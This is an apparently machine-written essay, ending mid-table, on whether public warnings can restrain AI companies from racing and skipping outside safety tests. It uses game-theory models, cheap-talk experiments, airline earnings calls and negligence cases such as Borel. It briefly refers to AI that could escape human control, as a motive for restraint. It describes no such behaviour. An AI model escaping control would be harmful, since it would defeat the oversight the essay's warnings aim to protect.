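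Pressure to sign creates the opposite error. The two writers who started the forum debate wanted their community to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join AI companies and stay silent. One reader objected that such a norm would lead people to sign statements more extreme than their real views. That would again be preference falsification, this time in favour of the warning. Rivals who suspected it would give the signatures less weight, while those who didn't would expect more restraint than the signatories intended.

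Even an accurate correction has little effect unless it reaches someone who can act on it. Saudi husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job, so correcting a husband's beliefs could quickly change behaviour. But an engineer who learns that her colleagues share her worries about dropping outside tests still can't decide to keep the tests. She can object, refuse the work or leave, and what she has learned affects the company only if enough people would do one of these things together.

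## When common knowledge changes what a company does

Managers deciding whether to drop outside testing will compare what their company would gain from each choice, and both gains depend on what rivals do. A public statement can change what managers expect rivals to do, but whether that changes their decision depends on how the two gains then compare.

Suppose there are only two companies. Each either holds back by keeping the tests or adopts the practice of skipping them. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both adopt. If only one adopts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, because customers leave for the rival that released its model two months earlier.

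This is an assurance game. A company that is sure its rival will hold back expects 4 from doing the same and 3 from adopting. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from adopting. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3.

A company that has no idea whether its rival will hold back, and so assumes a 50% chance, will adopt the practice even though both would rather hold back. A statement that raises its confidence in the rival's restraint from 50% to 60% won't change that decision, but one that raises it from 60% to 70% will.

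If the lone adopter gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because customers who switch rarely come back, adopting is worth 2 + 3*p*. Holding back would then be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each company gains by adopting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Common knowledge alone cannot help here, because even a company that is certain its rival will hold back gains 1 by adopting, compared with 2 if it is certain its rival will adopt.

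Companies can also be wrong about each other's payoffs. Suppose both are really in the assurance game, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would get 5 as a lone adopter and is therefore certain to adopt. Each can then be at most 50% confident that the other will hold back, so both adopt. If a statement cuts this suspicion to 20%, that confidence can rise as high as 80%, and both can hold back. But a company that no longer suspects its rival will still adopt if it thinks the rival suspects it.

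### What a cost to the adopter changes

Outsiders such as customers and regulators can reduce a company's payoff from adopting the practice. If they reduce it by *c*, the confidence required for restraint in the assurance game falls from 2/3 to (2 − *c*)/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the required confidence is 2 − *c*, so restraint becomes possible once *c* exceeds 1.

Companies find it harder to trust their rivals to hold back when there are more of them. Suppose there are five companies, and holding back is worthwhile for one only if the other four also hold back. If those four decide independently and each holds back with probability *q*, the chance that they all do is *q*⁴, which exceeds 2/3 only if *q* is above 90%.

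| Extra cost of adopting | Assurance game, two companies | Assurance game, five companies | Prisoner's dilemma, two companies | Prisoner's dilemma, five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% | Never | Never |
| 1 | 33% | 76% | Never | Never |
| 1.5 | 17% | 64% | 50% | 84% |

The percentages are the confidence a company needs in each rival before it will hold back. For five companies, they probably overstate how hard it is to hold back, because rivals who read the same statement don't decide independently. If the same news would lead either all four rivals to hold back or all four to adopt, a company without extra costs would need only 67% confidence that the group will hold back.

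A penalty of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where a statement that raises confidence can help again. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to do this, so a mild penalty is useful only to companies that already had a reason to hold back.

### Harm to the adopter and harm to everyone

The danger itself can deter a company from adopting a harmful practice if the harm would fall on that company. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race to lead in AI, assumes in its main version that developers who skip safety measures bear the risk themselves. A warning about such a harm can work without coordination, because a company that believes skipping tests would harm it by more than 2 will keep them whatever its rivals do.

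Harm to everyone gives a company a much weaker reason to hold back. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each adoption does 100 units of damage to the world, of which each company suffers 0.5. A self-interested company counts only that 0.5, and it would hold back only if its own share were more than 1. It is therefore still tempted to adopt, even if it is common knowledge that the other 99.5 units fall on others.

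A catastrophe that also ruins the companies is a harder case. Suppose every company loses *h* if even one adopts the practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain its rival will hold back will then do the same if *h* exceeds 1, because adopting would cause the loss. But if the rival is going to adopt anyway, the company loses *h* either way and still gains 2 by adopting too. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 2/(1 + *h*).

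For a shared loss of 3, that is 50%. If the loss of 3 fell only on the adopter, the company would hold back even if it were certain that its rival would adopt. But a shared loss of any size gives a company no reason to hold back if it is sure that someone else will cause it.

When there are many developers, at least one will probably go ahead with something the others consider unsafe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Most of these programmes were presumably far from the frontier, but a single one near it is enough to worry a company.

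### Which game are AI companies in?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied, "I would prefer that." In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. If the two men meant what they said, their companies would be in an assurance game.

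People who want their own side to race to AGI usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the opponent does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the payoffs this view implies. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

The answer may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by staying level with safety research. An outcome is stable if neither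 firm would gain by being the only one to change course. If the risk is low, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. If the risk is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are stable, as in the assurance game.

In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the in-between range runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. At a rate of 0.9, two firms that start level each earn 0.400 times their current rate of profit by pacing together and 0.345 times by racing together. But slowing down alone doesn't pay. A firm with a small lead that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.340 times its current rate.

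Below a rate of 0.5, the firms would earn more by racing together than by pacing together. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms have no shared interest in restraint that a statement could appeal to. But Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the damage to society.

A warning could therefore help in two ways. If it persuades both firms that the risk is higher than they thought, it can move them into the range where pacing is stable. Once they are there, it can help each firm expect the other to pace. Evidence about the danger might be enough for the first effect, but the second depends on what each firm believes about its rival.

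Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern for two states that can each either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty, their formulas give an assurance game, where each state prefers to pause only if the other does, when losing control would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses even if the other doesn't.

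Roussel and colleagues read the warnings of 2023 and 2025, along with opinion polls and new government institutes, as signs that the perceived cost is rising. That is plausible, but the cost could still be below 1.6, and decision-makers may not share the public's worry. They also treat the cost as a fact that both states see alike. They leave each state's beliefs about the other's beliefs to future work, although a public statement is supposed to change those beliefs.

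The companies may also face different payoffs. In the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Suppose that a company that is behind would get 5 by adopting alone, while the leader would get 3. The company behind will adopt the practice regardless of what it believes about the leader. A leader that knows this will adopt it too, so common knowledge of the payoffs would guarantee the bad outcome.

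### Information about capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model that seems to imply that companies in a race are safer if they know less. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the teams' enmity.

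Armstrong and colleagues vary only what the teams know about capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, high enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters little, lower enmity (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

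In both cases, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. They then have to choose a safety level that suits an average race, whereas knowing that a rival is close behind would give them a reason to cut safety. But when capability and enmity are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding competitors can matter more than any of this. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the table becomes 60%.

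Later work is more favourable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites a finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

None of this shows whether companies should know more about the danger, because in all three cases that Armstrong and colleagues compare, every team already knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting safety. Their result is a reason for caution about a warning that also reveals how close a company is to a breakthrough, but not about one that states only that skipping tests is dangerous.

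It might help more to know whether a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and the risk of disaster lasts as long as either continues. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race never goes beyond the point where the growing risk outweighs the profit from one more step. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. That point comes sooner if the firms believe the danger is greater. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, doubling the risk moves it from about 3.5 units of time after the start to 1.7.

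If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may instead race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Trust therefore works much as it does in the assurance game, except that faster news can sometimes make things worse, because at intermediate trust it can lead each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

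A public warning can raise trust, but it doesn't let firms see their rivals' progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. But it also finds that if the danger is great enough, pacing survives no matter how long firms can hide their progress.

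### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Soon after the March 2023 letter, a contributor to an online forum argued that common knowledge could restrain AI developers much as mutual assured destruction restrains nuclear states. Each state knows that an attack would bring retaliation and that both sides would lose more than they could gain. By the same argument, the heads of the leading AI companies could abandon the race if they all knew that continuing it would probably produce an AI nobody could control, and all knew that the others knew this too. The contributor reasoned that a company would then gain nothing by being first, because such an AI would destroy the world whoever built it.

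The payoffs partly support this. As the shared loss *h* grows, the confidence a company needs in its rival, 2/(1 + *h*), approaches zero, and at a loss of 99 it is only 2%. But a company so sure of its own destruction would decide almost entirely on that belief and hardly need to know what its rivals think. Common knowledge matters more when the expected loss is moderate, but the comparison with certain destruction doesn't fit that case.

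Developers also disagree about how likely the destruction is. A company that sees only a 1% chance of losing 99 expects to lose 0.99 by adopting. In the prisoner's dilemma, that isn't enough to make it hold back, however much it trusts its rival.

Nuclear deterrence also relies on a deliberate response. The victim of an attack has weapons and a reason to use them, whereas a company that trains a dangerous model can expect no counterattack from its competitors. Some writers have suggested that the United States and China could sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. That would be closer to deterrence, but it depends on government threats rather than shared knowledge of a danger.

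The forum writer conceded that nuclear restraint is fragile and grows more fragile as more states acquire weapons, but argued that each year without a war gains time. For AI, the writer thought regulation would also have to limit how many people could build an uncontrollable system. Restraint is also difficult with AI because, although everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, nobody knows which new model would escape control. Companies can earn money from every model before that one.

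### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments on this kind of uncertainty, designed with climate change in mind. The experiments put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group didn't buy enough chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, knowing that the pledges were not binding.

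In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss. If each student bought 15, all ended with €32.50, and if nobody bought any, all ended with €16. Both outcomes are stable, as in the assurance game. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, the students knew that they needed 150 chips but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. All ten groups avoided it.

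For the other 20 groups, a computerised wheel chose the required number, between 100 and 200, after the students had bought their chips. Average purchases fell to fewer than 80 chips. The loss was certain in 16 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. When students knew the required number in advance, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but most bought fewer than they had pledged when they didn't know it.

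The students failed even though they all knew the same rules. When the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Each chip also earns €0.05, so a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to the student who buys it. Uncertainty about the threshold had turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

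By the same reasoning, groups should be able to cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges and ten groups of ten students for each range.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
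|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but no group avoided it when the range was 140 to 160. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication. The sharp change between the two narrow ranges is new evidence, though it comes from only 20 groups.

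By this standard, the 2023 Statement supplied the less useful kind of information, because it described how bad the worst outcome could be but not which models or practices would cause it. Still, a warning might have more effect on AI developers who doubt that there will be a catastrophe at all than the experiment suggests, because even the students who were unsure how bad their loss would be knew that it would be at least €10.

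Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate less when the threshold is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no threshold. The extra cooperation may not be enough to keep them safe. In 2012, groups facing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips bought 77 on average, although the theory predicted they would buy none. Any group that bought fewer than 100 was certain to suffer the loss.

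## Why rivals might believe words that bind no one

In the two-company assurance game, a company should keep its outside tests only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. The rival can announce that it will, but economists call such an announcement cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as communication that is costless, non-binding and unverifiable.

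Words that bind no one can still be worth believing, because a listener who acts on them affects the speaker too. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who is the only one who knows her ability. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

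The employer could also ignore Sally when she has no reason to lie. If it treats everything she says as noise, she gains nothing by choosing her words carefully, and if she then speaks carelessly, the employer is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin accept that this is logically consistent, but they think it absurd for people who share a language. They argue that in practice listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

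### When a company would keep its word

Farrell and Rabin call a message about the speaker's own plans self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. They call the message self-signalling if a speaker who planned something else would not want the listener to believe it.

Suppose one of the two companies announces that it will keep its outside tests. If the rival believes this and keeps its own tests, the announcing company gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The announcement is therefore self-committing, which is why Farrell thinks the rival might believe it.

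Aumann objected in 1990 that a speaker who meant to break the agreement might send the same message. A company that plans to skip the tests gets 3 if its rival keeps them and 2 if the rival skips them too, so this company also wants the rival to believe that it will keep them. On this view, the rival learns from the announcement only what the company would like the rival to do, which the rival already knew.

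How far the objection applies depends on what a company gets if it alone skips the tests.

| Payoff from skipping alone | Would a company keep its word if its rival believed it? | Would a company that plans to skip gain by saying "we will hold back"? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes (4 against 2) | No (2 either way) |
| 3, the assurance game | Yes (4 against 3) | Yes (3 against 2) |
| 5, the prisoner's dilemma | No (4 against 5) | Yes (5 against 2) |

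Farrell argued in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. He found Aumann's objection compelling when a company decides what to do before it decides what to say. He was less sure when the company speaks first, since it may then choose to keep the tests because it thinks its rival believed it.

An announcement can also be useful without being proof. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival plans to keep the tests, and that any rival with this plan would announce it. If every rival that plans to skip the tests would announce the same thing, hearing the announcement leaves the chance at 50%. If half of them would refuse to lie, the chance rises to two-thirds, the point at which holding back becomes the company's better choice. If three-quarters would refuse, it rises to 80%.

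### Is a warning easier to believe than a promise?

"Skipping outside tests is dangerous" is a claim about the world rather than the speaker's plans, but a company may still have a motive to exaggerate the danger. In the assurance game, each company does better if its rival keeps testing, whether the company itself keeps testing (a payoff of 4 instead of 0) or skips the tests (3 instead of 2). Each company would therefore like its rival to overestimate the danger of skipping tests.

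*Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemma* describes an experiment with a similar problem. Three players each receive a private hint about how much their contributions to a common fund will return to the group, and then send one another messages. Each player does best to report a high return whatever the hint, because this encourages the others to contribute and carries no penalty. In theory the messages are therefore useless, but earlier experiments suggest that some people dislike lying, which could make the messages informative.

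Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that vague words can be credible even when exact ones are not, if the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Suppose a company privately rates a danger from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and always wants its rival to believe a figure 10 points higher. The rival can't trust an exact number, because if it subtracted 10 points from whatever it heard, the company would add another 10.

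Suppose instead that the company can only call the danger "minor" or "serious". It will say "minor" if its rating is below 30 and "serious" if above. The rating then averages 15 when the rival hears "minor" and 65 when it hears "serious". A company with a rating of 20 would like the rival to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "minor". But a company that wanted its rival to believe a figure 25 points higher than its rating would always say "serious", so the rival would learn nothing from the word.

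Drafters of a warning have a reason to be vague besides attracting signatures, because rivals may find "dangerous" more believable than "a 30% chance of disaster", though they learn less from it.

A warning is more convincing if the speaker loses something by giving it. Suppose a company warns against skipping tests by publishing embarrassing faults that outside testers found in its own model, and loses customers as a result. If both companies would otherwise skip the tests, persuading the rival to keep them raises the company's payoff from 2 to 4 if it keeps them too, but only from 2 to 3 if it skips them anyway. If publishing the faults lowers its payoff by 1.5, the company gains from publishing only if it means to keep testing.

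In the prisoner's dilemma, a company can't prove that it will keep testing by making a statement that harms it. A company that persuades its rival to keep testing and then skips its own tests gains 3, while one that means to keep testing gains only 2, so any loss large enough to deter the first would also deter the second. Signing a one-sentence warning also usually does a company far less harm than publishing its own faults.

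Rivals can also ask who would benefit if they took the advice. If the company furthest behind calls for longer tests, the others may suspect that it wants time to catch up. The same call is harder to dismiss when it comes from a company that is ready to release its model and would lose by waiting. Even that company may have mixed motives, because calling its own product dangerously powerful also advertises it.

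Agreement among rivals is good evidence if each has reached its own judgement. Suppose a company will call a practice dangerous 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the practice is dangerous, one warning should raise that to 60%, and five independent warnings should raise it to 88%. If four of the companies are just repeating the fifth, the probability should stay at 60%.

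Rivals need much less trust in a company's warning if they can check the evidence themselves. If the company publishes the test that exposed a fault in its model, its rivals can verify the warning by running the same test on their own models. In this respect a warning can be more credible than a promise, because nobody can verify today that a company will still be using outside testers in two years. But a company that believes the warning must still guess what its rival will do, unless the danger would fall mainly on whoever skips the tests.

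### What people did in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested non-binding messages in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). In one of their games, two players each chose between a safe option that always paid 800 points and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risk was worth taking only for a player who was at least 80% sure of the other. Each session had 22 rounds, and in the last 11 the share of pairs in which both players took the risk depended heavily on who could announce a plan beforehand:

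- With no announcements, it was 0%.
- With an announcement from one player, it was 53%.
- With simultaneous announcements from both, it was 90%.

Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, concludes that messages help in such games by reassuring players about each other, and that two-way messages do this best. When only one player sends a message, that player learns nothing about the partner's plans. A joint statement is closer to two-way messaging because each signatory learns what the others have signed.

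Players in this game had no reason to mislead anyone, because the safe option paid 800 whatever their partner did. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) changed the payoffs to test Aumann's objection. In their second game, the safe option paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so even a player who meant to play safe wanted the partner to take the risk. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who each played one game for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half the sessions, both players announced their plans first.

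| | Both took the risk, without announcements | Both took the risk, with announcements | Players who took the risk after both had announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to mislead | 2% | 70% | More than 96% |
| Reason to mislead | 5.5% | 18.5% | Less than 50% |

Players announced the risky choice about equally often in both games, but they kept their word much less often when they had a reason to mislead. This supports Aumann's view, although announcements still seem to have helped a little in the second game.

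In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) got a very different result with payoffs that also gave players a reason to mislead. His experiments at a university in Barcelona involved 252 people. In the main version, one player in each pair sent a written note announcing a choice, and then both chose. He tried three sets of payoffs, one of which required the same two-thirds confidence as the two-company game.

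Players announced the risky choice in 95% of their notes, and 94% of those who did so then made that choice. Both players took the risk in 86% of pairs, compared with 13% to 21%, depending on the payoffs, when nobody sent notes. When Charness used the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, players promised to cooperate in 79% of their notes, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so, which shows that writing a promise down was not enough to make people keep it.

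Charness also tested Farrell's point about the order of decisions by having senders make their choice before writing the note, and both players knew this. His earlier working paper, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), reports that after a note announcing the risky choice, both players took the risk in only 46% of pairs, compared with 90% when the note came first. Of the six groups that chose before writing, two nearly always took the risk, two soon gave it up, and two were still divided after ten rounds. Six groups are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but the order clearly mattered.

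This suggests that a warning will work better if AI companies sign it before they have decided on a practice. A company that has not yet planned its next release can still take its rivals' signatures into account. If it has already promised customers a date that leaves no time for outside tests, its rivals have good reason to doubt its signature.

It isn't clear why the results in Manchester and Barcelona differ so much. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may find a written note more credible than a message on a computer, or that the two groups of participants had different expectations of each other. So with payoffs like those of the two companies, talk might produce joint restraint less than a fifth of the time or more than four-fifths.

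A 2010 meta-analysis covered a wider range of experiments, combining 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation in social dilemmas, the class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. It was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person from a group that talked face to face would cooperate more than a random person from a silent group about 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For written messages, the figure is 63%.

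Company heads might therefore reassure one another more by meeting than by signing a written statement, although competition law limits what they can discuss. The meta-analysis also found a stronger effect in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with five companies.

Talk can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by not cooperating. Farrell and Rabin point out that when the stakes are moderate, people often behave as if they would rather cooperate if the other person does, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Students playing for about $10 may feel this way, but company managers with billions of dollars at stake might not.

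Talk can even reduce cooperation. In another experiment, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could announce their intentions, but errors sometimes changed their moves. Announcements increased cooperation when the payoff from cooperating was high and reduced it when the payoff was low.

If words are hard to believe, seeing what the other side has done may work better. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares announcements with information about a partner's choice in the previous round. Announcements were more effective in games where the payoffs made them credible, and information about past choices was more effective in the other games.

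### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

The best evidence from a real industry comes from American airlines. Their executives discuss results and plans with investors on public quarterly earnings calls, and on many of these calls they spoke of "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in how many seats they offered. Fewer seats usually mean higher fares, so critics suspected the airlines of using the calls to coordinate with one another.

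Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden investigated this suspicion in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (2022). They used text analysis to identify the calls on which the legacy airlines, the older carriers such as American, Delta and United, discussed capacity discipline. In a summary for ProMarket, they report that the topic came up on 54% of these airlines' calls after 2002.

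They then looked at how many seats the airlines offered on routes that more than one airline served. When all the legacy airlines on a route had discussed capacity discipline, the number of seats was 2% lower. On a route with ten flights a day and 150 seats on each, that is 30 fewer seats a day, or about one fewer flight every five days.

The talk and the cuts might have had a common cause. If fuel became more expensive, each airline might independently speak of discipline and cut flights. But Aryal and colleagues found that seats fell only when the legacy airlines discussed discipline at the same time. Suppose Delta speaks of discipline and United doesn't. If Delta were simply responding to fuel prices, it should cut seats even on the routes where it competes with United.

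An earlier version of *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* estimated the fall in seats at 1.79%. It also rejected the explanation that each airline was only telling investors about cuts it had chosen on its own. A 2018 draft, *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry*, estimated the fall at between 1.13% and 1.45%. All the versions find a fall, but its size is less certain.

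None of these checks can fully replace an experiment, because the executives chose when to speak. They may have spoken of discipline mainly when they already expected their rivals to show it. In that case, the talk partly reflected confidence the airlines already had in one another, as well as adding to it.

Even so, the study is good evidence that public statements can change what large companies do without any contract between them. It also suggests that everyone needs to take part, since the effect appeared only where all the legacy airlines had spoken. If AI companies respond the same way, a statement signed by four of the five might have little effect where the fifth is a close competitor.

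However, the airlines had several advantages that AI companies may lack. Restraint was profitable in itself, because scarcer seats could sell for more. An AI company that spends two months on outside tests usually can't charge more for its model as a result. It gains mainly by avoiding harm, much of which might have fallen on other people.

The airlines also met on the same routes year after year and could see how many seats their rivals offered. Farrell and Rabin explain how repeated contact can sustain restraint between two competitors. Each holds back as long as the other does, and both return to ordinary competition for good if either cheats. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a company that cheats gets 5 in that round and 2 in every later one, instead of 4 each time. Holding back is worthwhile if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round.

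If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the cheat gets 5 twice, and the chance of another round must be at least 58% for restraint to be worthwhile. An airline can see from published timetables that a rival has added flights, but AI companies may not learn for months that a rival has shortened its tests. If an untested model causes a catastrophe, there may be no later round in which to respond.

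The airlines also had less to lose than AI companies do from trusting a rival by mistake. If an airline cut its seats by 2% and then found that its rivals had not, it could restore them the following season. If an AI company waits two months while its rival releases a model, it may never win back the customers it loses.

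## How outsiders raise the cost of a named danger

A company that trusts none of its rivals may still keep its outside tests if skipping them would be costly enough. Given the payoffs in the two-company examples, an extra cost above 2 is enough even if the rival is certain to skip them. A public warning gives customers, courts and regulators a reason, and sometimes the legal grounds, to impose that cost.

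### What a published warning does in court

In American law, someone injured by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. Companies generally don't have to guard against dangers that nobody could have foreseen, so her case can depend on proving that the company knew or should have known of the danger, and a published warning helps her prove it.

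Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust, disabled him. He sued eleven makers of asbestos insulation for failing to warn him, but died before the trial. The makers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. In *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973) rejected this argument on behalf of a federal appeals court. One expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects appeared before 1935, and the makers' own expert agreed that the danger was "rather common knowledge" in the 1930s. The workers generally did not know of it and told one another that the dust dissolved in the lungs.

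The court held each maker to the knowledge of an expert. A maker had to keep up with published research, and the court presumed that it knew the findings. Each maker also had to test its own products, which none of these companies had done. A company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't read a warning or hadn't checked whether the warning applied to its product.

The jury had found for Borel under strict liability, a rule that can make the seller of an unreasonably dangerous product pay for harm even if the seller was careful. But Wisdom noted that the test for failure to warn is much the same under strict liability as under negligence, because a seller has to warn only of dangers it could foresee. The jury set the damages at $79,436.24. Nobody could tell which company's dust had harmed Borel, so the court made each of the six remaining companies liable for all the damages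 that earlier settlements had not covered.

The ruling came about 40 years after experts widely recognised the danger. In the meantime, a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men examined had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to appear. A study published in 1965 found signs of asbestosis in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers.

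### AI developers who knew of a risk

Courts have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI. A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026), the judge let most of her claims proceed, reasoning that the danger came from the defendants' own decision to release the app and that they could foresee and reduce the harm. The case settled in January 2026, so it set no precedent.

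Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that knowingly releasing a model with a highly significant risk might justify punitive damages on top of compensation. One current lawsuit resembles the example of the skipped tests. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. If the leading developers had all signed a statement calling such shortcuts dangerous, the family's lawyers could presumably use it to argue that no reasonable company would have taken them.

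A vague warning would be less useful to outsiders than one that names a specific danger. A court will want to know whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* points out that AI executives have spoken publicly of dangers as great as human extinction, but such statements do little to show that a company should have expected its chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicide.

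Developers could still claim that they couldn't have predicted exactly how their model would fail. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that this should be a weaker defence for AI, because developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would avoid the question by applying strict liability, as American courts do to blasting with dynamite. A warning would then matter less as proof of what a company knew, but it could still help persuade a court that strict liability should apply.

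Liability works badly for the largest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns show the damages it should expect to pay if it is liable no matter how careful it was.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damages, paid in full | Expected damages, capped at $5 billion |
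|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
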